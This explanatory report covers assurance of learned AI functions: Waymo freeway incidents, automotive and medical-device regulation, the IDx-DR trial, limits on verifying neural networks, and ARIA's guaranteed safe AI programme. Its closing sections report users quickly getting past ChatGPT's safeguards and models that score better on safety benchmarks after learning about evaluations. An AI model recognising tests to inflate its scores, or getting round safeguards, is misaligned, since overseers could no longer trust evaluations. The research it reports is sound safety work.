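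On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere.

Waymo filed two more recalls the following week. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's signal and then lost sight of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update for these intersections on 6 November and knew of no collisions or injuries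 from the closed lanes.

None of this contradicts the crash comparison, which covers only surface streets and counts only collisions. A car can pass many school buses before a child steps out, so the crash record may look excellent while a serious hazard remains. The three cars at Burlingame also show how fleet errors differ from human errors. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but every Waymo car with the same software may make the same mistake.

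### What the standards ask for

Engineers knew early that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, did not suit neural networks. For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues reviewed the research and held workshops with Swedish car industry experts, who confirmed that the standard "largely contravenes the nature" of deep networks. The team still expected deep networks to become central to automotive software, and recommended simulated tests and "safety cages", a form of runtime monitor.

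Three later documents address the gap. One of them, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. As the National Academies explain, a system may work as intended and still meet a situation beyond its abilities, or one in which people misuse it. For example, a camera network may miss a pedestrian in low sun. Under the standard, developers look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the danger from those they find, and gather evidence that few unknown ones remain. Gathering that evidence again raises the problem of testing for rare events.

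ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) directly addresses AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the component, control the quality of its data, argue that the evidence is sufficient, and monitor its performance in service. This is close to the learning assurance that European aviation regulators want. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

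UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle with no human driver. It lists hazards and weak arguments that the developer must consider, including gaps in training data and changes to a learned component. It also requires measurements in service that could show the safety argument to be wrong, as repeated violations after a software fix would. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and leaves the developer to justify one.

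### Permission to drive

US federal law does not require carmakers to follow any of these documents. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard tests whether software can drive. NHTSA does not approve a model before sale, but it can investigate afterwards and require a recall. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must show the FAA that a design is safe before the agency certifies it.

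States fill part of the gap. California requires permits for driverless testing and for carrying passengers, while other states require much less. When Waymo wanted to use a new vehicle and expand its territory in California, it asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan (Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, 2026).

The contrast with aviation supports the earlier point that missing assurance keeps a product out only where a regulator can demand evidence first. On American roads, developers could start with limited evidence and collect the rest while driving in traffic. California's order now requires evidence first on freeways. A year after Waymo began taking passengers on them, it must show the state that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways.

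## Medical devices cleared on clinical evidence

Learned functions are common in medical devices but rare in civil aviation, even though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices of moderate or high risk before a company can sell them. A regulator's power to demand evidence first therefore does not by itself make learned functions rare.

By the end of June 2026, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) estimates that these represent 1,195 different devices, because a new version of a product often gets its own entry. The FDA authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. The list is incomplete, since the agency compiles it mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it doesn't show how many hospitals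 use each device.

### What the devices do

Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the entries (76%), cardiology for 154 (10%) and neurology for 73 (5%). The products include software that alerts a stroke team to a suspected blocked artery and software that points out polyps during a colonoscopy. About a quarter of the entries are for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, where the AI typically reduces noise in the image or helps position the patient.

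Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted the 1,357 entries on the list in January 2026 by function. They found that 57.5% interpret images or signals, 28% give a clinician an alert, prediction or risk score, and 7.7% help to plan or deliver treatment. The rest take measurements or manage information.

Most of these devices inform a decision that the user makes. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) examined 104 devices that the FDA authorised between May 2021 and April 2023. In 52% of them, a user had to confirm or approve the AI's output. Another 27% supplied information without requiring confirmation, and 21% made a decision without it. Nearly all the devices used medical images, so the shares may differ for those that don't, such as heart monitors or sleep tests.

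The FDA puts devices in three risk classes. Rowe and colleagues found 98.8% of the AI entries in the middle class and 16 in the highest. The pattern resembles what Pulina and Tacchella described in 2010, although these classes are not integrity levels. Learned functions are common where an error could injure a patient but a clinician can usually catch it, and rare where the risk is greatest.

### Equivalence to an existing device

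Alshahrani found that 96.2% of the entries took the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. This means that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate for the same use. The manufacturer can often show this with laboratory measurements or by running the software on stored scans, and the route does not require a trial on new patients. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate and takes the De Novo route, which 40 entries did. The remaining 21 went through premarket approval, the most demanding route, which the FDA reserves for high-risk devices.

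Each De Novo device can serve as a predicate for others. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that notifies stroke teams of a suspected blockage. That authorisation created a category under which 27 manufacturers have since received 85 clearances. Alshahrani also cites earlier research that found the predicates of many AI devices trace back to products without AI.

Performance can decline along such chains. Suppose the first device detects 90% of strokes and the FDA accepts each successor as equivalent if it is no more than two percentage points worse than its predicate. The fifth successor could then detect only 80%, even though every device passed its comparison. The FDA can prevent this by attaching fixed requirements, called special controls, to a device category. Alshahrani leaves open whether the controls for the most heavily used categories have kept up with the technology.

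The clinical evidence behind the list is uneven. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 505 had a reported study of clinical performance, 218 had none, and 180 had missing information. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the listed devices to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Three had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Such a search can miss trials, and software that sharpens an image does not need a mortality study. Still, few listed devices have evidence as good as that for the diabetic eye disease detector that the FDA authorised in 2018.

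### The trial of the eye disease detector

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, though early treatment often prevents this. The detector, IDx-DR, examines photographs of a patient's eyes in an ordinary clinic and reports whether the damage is more than mild, in which case the patient should see a specialist. It was the first device in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

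The software looks for the signs that doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It has a separate detector for each sign, and most of the detectors are neural networks. Another learned algorithm combines their outputs into a single answer.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 test of the software in ten primary care clinics. The clinics enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and then took two pictures of each eye. Professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these without seeing the software's results. The developer paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and denied the developer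 access to it until the trial ended.

The software and the experts both gave a result for 819 patients. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) was 90.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that these figures beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% they had discussed with the FDA. The formal test was easier to pass, since it required ruling out only values below 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target.

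To find enough cases, the clinics began partway through to recruit patients with especially high blood sugar, who supplied 101 of the 198 cases. Among the 500 patients recruited in the ordinary way, 97 had the disease, or 19.4%. At that rate, a thousand patients with usable photographs would divide as follows:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 169 | 75 | 244 |
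| Software clears the patient | 25 | 731 | 756 |
| Total | 194 | 806 | 1,000 |

The software would be wrong about one patient in ten. Roughly three in ten referrals would be unnecessary, and about 3% of the patients it cleared would have the disease. These proportions depend on how common the disease is. In a clinic where only 10% of patients had it, the software would make 87 correct referrals per thousand and 84 unnecessary ones.

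The missed cases were mostly the less urgent ones. Using the photographs alone, the experts identified 38 patients whose sight was in danger, and the software detected 37 of them. When the experts also used cross-sectional scans of the retina, which reveal swelling that photographs can miss, they identified 51 such patients, and the software detected 47. It gave no answer for another 33 patients because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease, so a clinic has to refer such patients too.

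Existing care is a low standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite figures showing that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, and that ophthalmologists detected between 33% and 73% of cases in earlier studies. If half of the thousand patients saw ophthalmologists who found 73% of cases, they would detect about 71 of the 194. The software would detect 169, but only patients who then saw a specialist would benefit.

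An almost identical version of the software had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower detection rate in the trial mainly to stricter expert grading and to photographs taken by novices. A developer who relied on the laboratory figure would have predicted 6 missed cases per thousand patients instead of 25.

The trial did not measure whether the software prevents vision loss, or how well it detects other eye diseases. Six of the eleven patients with a possible sign of glaucoma received no referral, so a patient could be badly misled by taking a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

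According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer has since reported that more than 1,000 clinics use the detector and has accepted legal liability for its diagnoses. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study the company ran at eight clinics when it paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. Competitors have also run trials. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials of a device called AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients in all.

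### Why a trial can take the place of a proof

A trial of this size can measure an error rate of one in ten. The number of diseased patients needed to estimate a sensitivity near 87% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × 0.872 × 0.128 / 0.05² ≈ 172

and the trial had 198. No trial could run for the billions of failure-free hours that a critical flight control function would need.

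Doctors can tolerate so many errors because the disease usually develops slowly and patients should have their eyes checked every year. If the software misses a patient this year, it has another chance to detect the disease next year. If its errors were independent from year to year, it would miss the same patient two years in a row only 1.6% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because whatever caused the software to miss the disease in an eye once may do so again.

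Each patient also counts as an independent observation, unlike the video frames from one landing approach. The software's answer for one patient does not change the next patient's photograph, so there is no closed loop like the one in collision avoidance. An average over separate patients therefore fairly describes how the detector will perform, as long as future patients and cameras resemble those in the trial. If a clinic's camera produces unfamiliar images, the software may make the same mistake about many of its patients.

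Finally, a specialist examines every patient the software refers before anyone starts treatment, so a false alarm leads to an extra appointment and some worry. This protects the 75 healthy patients in the table, but nobody reviews the patients the software clears, so the main safeguard for the 25 with missed disease is next year's screening.

Not every medical device meets these conditions. The prosthetic hand that Guidotti and colleagues tried to verify could drop an object before anyone could check its decision. An insulin pump that set its own doses would change the blood sugar readings it used to set the next dose. Trials of such devices are still useful, but they would have to cover long periods of continuous operation, and the devices would also need an independent limit on what they can do.

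### Recalls after authorisation

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions.

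Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison exaggerates the difference if AI devices are newer on average, because a device on sale for only a year can only have had an early recall. The study's survival analysis avoids this problem by accounting for each device's time on the market. It estimates that 3.4% of devices are recalled in their first year, then about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Recalls are therefore more common early on, which suggests that some faults appear only when hospitals start using a device.

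The study also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units and so discover more faults.

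The 2026 study by Ren and colleagues weakens the evidence for a link between clinical validation and recalls. They followed 903 devices until August 2024 and modelled the time to a first recall. Of the devices without a clinical study, 7.8% had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But once the model included other characteristics, the only association they highlighted was for devices whose study information was missing. These devices had 1.39 times the risk of devices with a study, but the interval, from 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no difference. They counted a factor as raising the risk if its estimated probability of doing so was at least 80%, a looser standard than most medical research uses.

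Whether a product included hardware was a much stronger predictor of recall. Recalls affected 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone, so many recalls may have been unrelated to a learned function. Problems with how people used a device were also associated with recalls, though with wide uncertainty. Such problems matter because most of these products rely on a clinician to catch their errors.

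A low rate of recalls is weak evidence that these devices work well, because recalls are a poor measure of how often a model is wrong. A tumour missed by the software looks like any other missed tumour, so the hospital may never connect the error with the software. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because nobody has to report it.

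### Approving updates in advance

Manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, so accuracy can decline when hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. A significant change to a model can require a new submission to the FDA, but a predetermined change control plan lets manufacturers make certain changes without one. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025 (The National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

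The manufacturer submits the plan with the original application. In it, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses how they would affect the device's benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has had such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers had to confirm that the update performed no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

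Keeping the original targets prevents performance from gradually declining along a chain of predicates. A test's design also affects whether it can reveal a decline. Suppose an old version detects 173 of 198 cases and an update detects 163. If the two versions were tested on different groups of patients, this difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. If both processed the same 198 cases, the developers could look only at the cases where the versions disagreed. If only the old version detected 15 of these and only the new one detected the other 5, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

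The plans cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that they do not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A device that kept learning in service would raise the same difficulty as NASA's F-15 controller. An FDA official said in late 2024 that the agency had not authorised any such device, according to MedTech Dive.

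Few companies use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Carvalho (2025) found that 15 of 1,016 AI devices had one at the end of 2024. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on later research covering 2023 to 2025, which found that most manufacturers of AI devices still did not use them.

### What the EU's AI Act will add

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices under medical device law. The AI Act will classify most AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk and add duties for their manufacturers. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) lists duties on data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The data governance duty resembles EASA's learning assurance. None of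 the duties requires formal proof.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them for medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament says the delay gives time to prepare the necessary standards and support. MedTech Europe (2026), the device industry's trade association, had asked the EU to go further and apply the AI requirements through medical device law alone, but lawmakers refused.

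The duties could be reduced before they apply. The European Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. A separate reform of device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, is still under negotiation and could remove devices from the direct scope of these duties.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the manufacturer defined the change in advance and documented it during the first assessment. These advance descriptions are similar to the American plans, but the Act does not say how detailed they must be. Freyer and colleagues note that the proposed reform would add similar plans to device law, but that these plans would not help with unanticipated changes.

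### Devices that generate text

Sensitivity and specificity make sense when every case has a right answer that experts can agree on. A language model that advises patients in free text can omit a warning, invent a fact or misjudge how urgent a symptom is, and no single error rate describes all of these. Mesko reports in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. This may reflect a lack of suitable applications as much as a lack of suitable tests. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

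## Proposals to prove general-purpose AI systems safe

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees for general-purpose AI systems, including large language models, which today's verifiers cannot handle. A way to produce such guarantees would come close to the general automated method for proving learned functions safe, the lack of which supposedly keeps them out of dangerous roles. "General" could mean that a method works for any model, for any safety property, or without human effort, and theory limits each of these differently.

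### Any model

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows that an algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a feed-forward ReLU network, which passes data through once from input to output, meets a specification that uses only linear arithmetic and logic. This may still take impractically long, because verification is NP-complete. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists for networks that may also use the S-shaped sigmoid function and similar functions.

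Recurrent networks are harder to verify. They feed their internal state back in at each step, so they can read a sequence of any length. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether some input sequence raises its output to one half. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) shows that robustness to small changes in the input is also undecidable when the network has unlimited memory and can therefore run any program.

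These theorems don't strictly apply to real machines, which have a finite number of states, but that helps very little because there are usually too many states to check. A recurrent network with ten internal numbers of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁶. Limiting the analysis to a fixed number of steps helps more, because the recurrent network is then equivalent to a long feed-forward one. Engineers can try to verify the next thousand steps of a flight, even though no general method covers a flight of unlimited length.

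Theoretical results are also discouraging for large language models, which are transformers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying simple properties of a simplified transformer can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Any property

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, not of how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

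Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI and explain it by supposing that somebody has built a perfect safety verifier. A programmer can then write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on the program's own code. If the verdict is "safe", the program produces a forbidden output. If the verdict is "unsafe", it behaves safely. The verifier is wrong either way, so it cannot be perfect. The theorem also covers programs that keep learning, provided the learning rule can be any computation.

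### Without human effort

The verifiers that handle ACAS Xu already run without human help once somebody has written the specification. For an undecidable class of systems, no algorithm finishes on every case, so people may have to supply an idea for the proof, such as a quantity that can never increase. But *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that, in any adequate formal framework, some AI systems are safe although nobody can prove it within that framework.

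The theorems rule out a method for proving safety that works on every system, including systems designed to defeat it. An engineer can avoid building those systems and instead design one whose safety can be proved. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture about whole numbers, and opens the valve on a pressurised tank if it finds one. Proving that the valve stays shut requires proving the conjecture. But if the engineer adds a lock that blocks the valve whenever the gauge shows pressure, the proof takes one line and doesn't depend on the conjecture.

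Melo and colleagues propose a similar lock for AI. A "judge" function checks each output, and ordinary code replaces any output that fails with a stock answer that passes. If the model always finishes its computation, the final output always passes the check, but somebody still has to write the judge. The guarantee can fail when a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge checks only one output at a time. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. In the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), they conclude that developers should build guarantees into a system's architecture instead of trying to establish them afterwards for an arbitrary model.

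### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed proposal of this kind is "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Ideally, this evidence is a proof that others can check. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

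A water tank shows how the components fit together. Suppose the tank is 10 metres deep, its drain removes a fifth of the water each minute, and a pump under the control of a neural network can add at most 1.5 metres a minute. The world model is

next level = 0.8 × level + inflow, with inflow between 0 and 1.5

and the specification is that the level never exceeds 10. The proof needs only the number 7.5. If the level is at most 7.5 now, then a minute later it is at most 0.8 × 7.5 + 1.5 = 7.5, and the same holds for every minute after that. Anyone can check this, and it makes no difference whether the network has ten weights or a billion.

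Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want in every context |
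| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. At level 8, a search of limited length has a known bound on how much it missed. The tank proof reaches level 10 on the verifier scale but only level 3 on the specification scale. On these scales, the ACAS Xu proofs about single advisories had a strong verifier but no world model.

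The paper outlines eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. One is a machine that makes DNA to order. A modest version would refuse every order that contains a sequence from a list of known pathogens. Its specification is a text search, so engineers could prove that ordinary software meets it. An ambitious version would refuse anything that could help make a dangerous substance and accept everything useful. That requires a world model of how molecules cause disease, and biologists have only part of one.

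### When the world model is wrong

Suppose debris blocks half of the tank's drain, so the drain removes only a tenth of the water each minute. With the pump at full power, the tank overflows in four minutes. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes the drain is clear.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps still guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second, an ε of one in a million guarantees only a 96.5% probability of staying safe for one hour. To meet the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, developers would need evidence that ε is below about three in a hundred trillion.

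Because nobody can predict human behaviour accurately, they suggest listing everything a person might do and proving safety for all of it. If the list includes a pedestrian sprinting into the road at any moment, engineers can prove a car safe only when it crawls, but if the list leaves out sprinting, the proof doesn't cover a child who sprints into the road.

They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen, not just the one working plan an attacker needs, and people might be unable to read or check the AI's own model. They reply more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets a regulator see and dispute them.

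### Harm and its measurement

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. If engineers instead specify something easier to measure, a powerful optimiser may satisfy the measure and still do harm.

Großmann thinks the problem is more fundamental, because the facts that make an action harmful may not exist yet. In one example, an AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which seems harmless. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. People's values also differ and change, partly because of AI, so a specification that suits people today may not suit them in ten years.

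The usual reply is to start with narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that provably work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. They also note that a whole machine may be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can state that a car must not hit anything even though they cannot define "pedestrian" in pixels. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, so the two papers disagree less than his title suggests. They disagree about systems that can do almost anything almost anywhere. Großmann has the stronger case on these, because nobody has produced even a draft of a suitable specification.

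The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. If the tank must never run dry either, the network has to respond to a level gauge, and the guarantee would no longer hold if the gauge stuck. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues want sensors and processors that provably reveal tampering. That would help against an attacker, but fog can still obscure a camera's view when nobody has tampered with it.

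### Checking the output instead of the network

The most practical part of the proposal is that nobody has to verify the neural network. For example, an AI system could propose a schedule for a power grid, together with a certificate showing that no line would carry more than its limit. A program would check the certificate before the operators used the schedule. This program can be small because the check is mostly arithmetic, although finding a good schedule may take an enormous model.

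Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring whether the world model still matches the sensor readings during operation, and switching to a trustworthy backup if it doesn't. They would also approve a system for a limited period, so that the verifier has less to prove. The monitor and backup are close to the Simplex architecture with an explicit world model added, and they have the same weakness, which is that the backup needs a safe state to put the machine in.

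### What ARIA has funded and changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been developing these ideas since mid-2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. It runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to develop mathematical tools, give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop AI that could use them, and run trials in industries such as energy and telecommunications. ARIA hoped the results would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

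ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, many of them on new mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems. Nine more teams received funding to work on safety-critical applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains, has not yet produced a guarantee. To prepare for one, it has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses.

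ARIA then changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of physical trials and turned to cybersecurity, though it let the existing projects finish. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

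ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of real software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Expert attackers will test the results under a call described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA has so far published the projects' aims but no findings.

The programme has moved from guaranteeing what AI does in the physical world to guaranteeing the software that AI writes. ARIA cancelled the larger trials before they began, so the change doesn't show that the original idea fails for power grids or factories. One of the best-funded attempts to test the idea on physical systems has been postponed, perhaps indefinitely, though Ammann still hopes to return to such systems as the tools mature.

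### The National Academies' research agenda

The National Academies committee identified ten research gaps, only one of which is about formal verification. Most of the others concern data, uncertainty and testing. The committee wants tools for specifying what training data must contain, and public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and rate how much harm an error in each could do. It also wants ways to detect networks that rely on coincidences in their data, and methods for evaluating a whole system throughout its life, which it says barely exist.

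One technique lets a classifier output a set of labels that has a stated probability, such as 99%, of containing the right one. A car could slow down whenever the set includes "pedestrian". At ten images a second, however, a 99% set would leave out the right label about 360 times an hour. The 99% also holds only while conditions resemble those in which engineers calibrated the classifier.

The committee also wants verification to cover realistic changes such as bad weather, which small adjustments to pixels cannot represent. One approach is to train a second network to generate effects such as fog, and then verify the classifier against everything that network can produce. The proof would cover only the generated fog, so someone would still have to show that real fog looks like the generated fog.

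The committee concluded that it is "not feasible" to scale existing verification methods far enough to give meaningful guarantees about the largest models. Dalrymple and colleagues could agree, since they would check the network's outputs rather than verify the network itself. But output checks help least with machines that have to perceive their surroundings, which are the committee's main concern. A program can check a power schedule against the limits of the power lines, but it can check "no pedestrian ahead" only against the same image or another sensor.

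### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026, AI systems settled several major open problems in mathematics with machine-checked proofs. This matters for safety because finding proofs used to take much of the effort in formal verification. In an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by experts, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. Ammann notes that the effort of writing such proofs has historically scaled badly with system size, and she expects AI to change that.

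Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because a small checking program can confirm that the proof is valid. Dalrymple adds that such a checker is much harder for an AI system to fool than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. His first choice for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

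However, a checker cannot determine whether the theorem is the right one. Suppose an AI system has to write a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and a person has to notice if that requirement is missing. Ammann acknowledges that once AI writes the proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully.

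Software is a good place to start because a specification sometimes already exists. If an AI system translates an old program into a safer language, for example, the new program should do what the old one did. Learned controllers are harder. Ammann's plan is to train "neural certificates", learned counterparts of the number 7.5 in the tank example. A certificate is difficult to find but much easier to check, so AI can do the searching. If this works for large controllers, it would remove one obstacle to verifying a closed loop. The proof would still depend on the model of the machine, as it did for the tank.

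Better proof-finding also cannot prove something false. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to the robustness of the road-sign classifiers, so no proof of that robustness can exist. Even a true property may have no short proof if it depends on how millions of weights happen to cancel out. AI could help more by writing conventional code that does the network's job and comes with a proof, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. For a task that code can do well, this would avoid most of the difficulties of assuring a learned function, but nobody has yet managed it for finding pedestrians in camera images.

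### What developers of language models offer instead

Developers of large language models mostly rely on tests. They measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests and pay people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, which set stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Dalrymple and colleagues compare these levels to the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, but a SIL sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures, whereas an AI Safety Level indicates how much damage the model could do.

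Tests can support only modest claims. By the failure-free formula, if a million random conversations produce no harmful answer, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers is below three in a million. A service that handles a billion conversations a day could still give up to 3,000 harmful answers daily. The formula also assumes that conversations are random, but users who want a harmful answer choose their questions deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI had examined the model behind ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

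A model may also behave differently when tested. Großmann describes an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts about evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that recognising a test can inflate the score.

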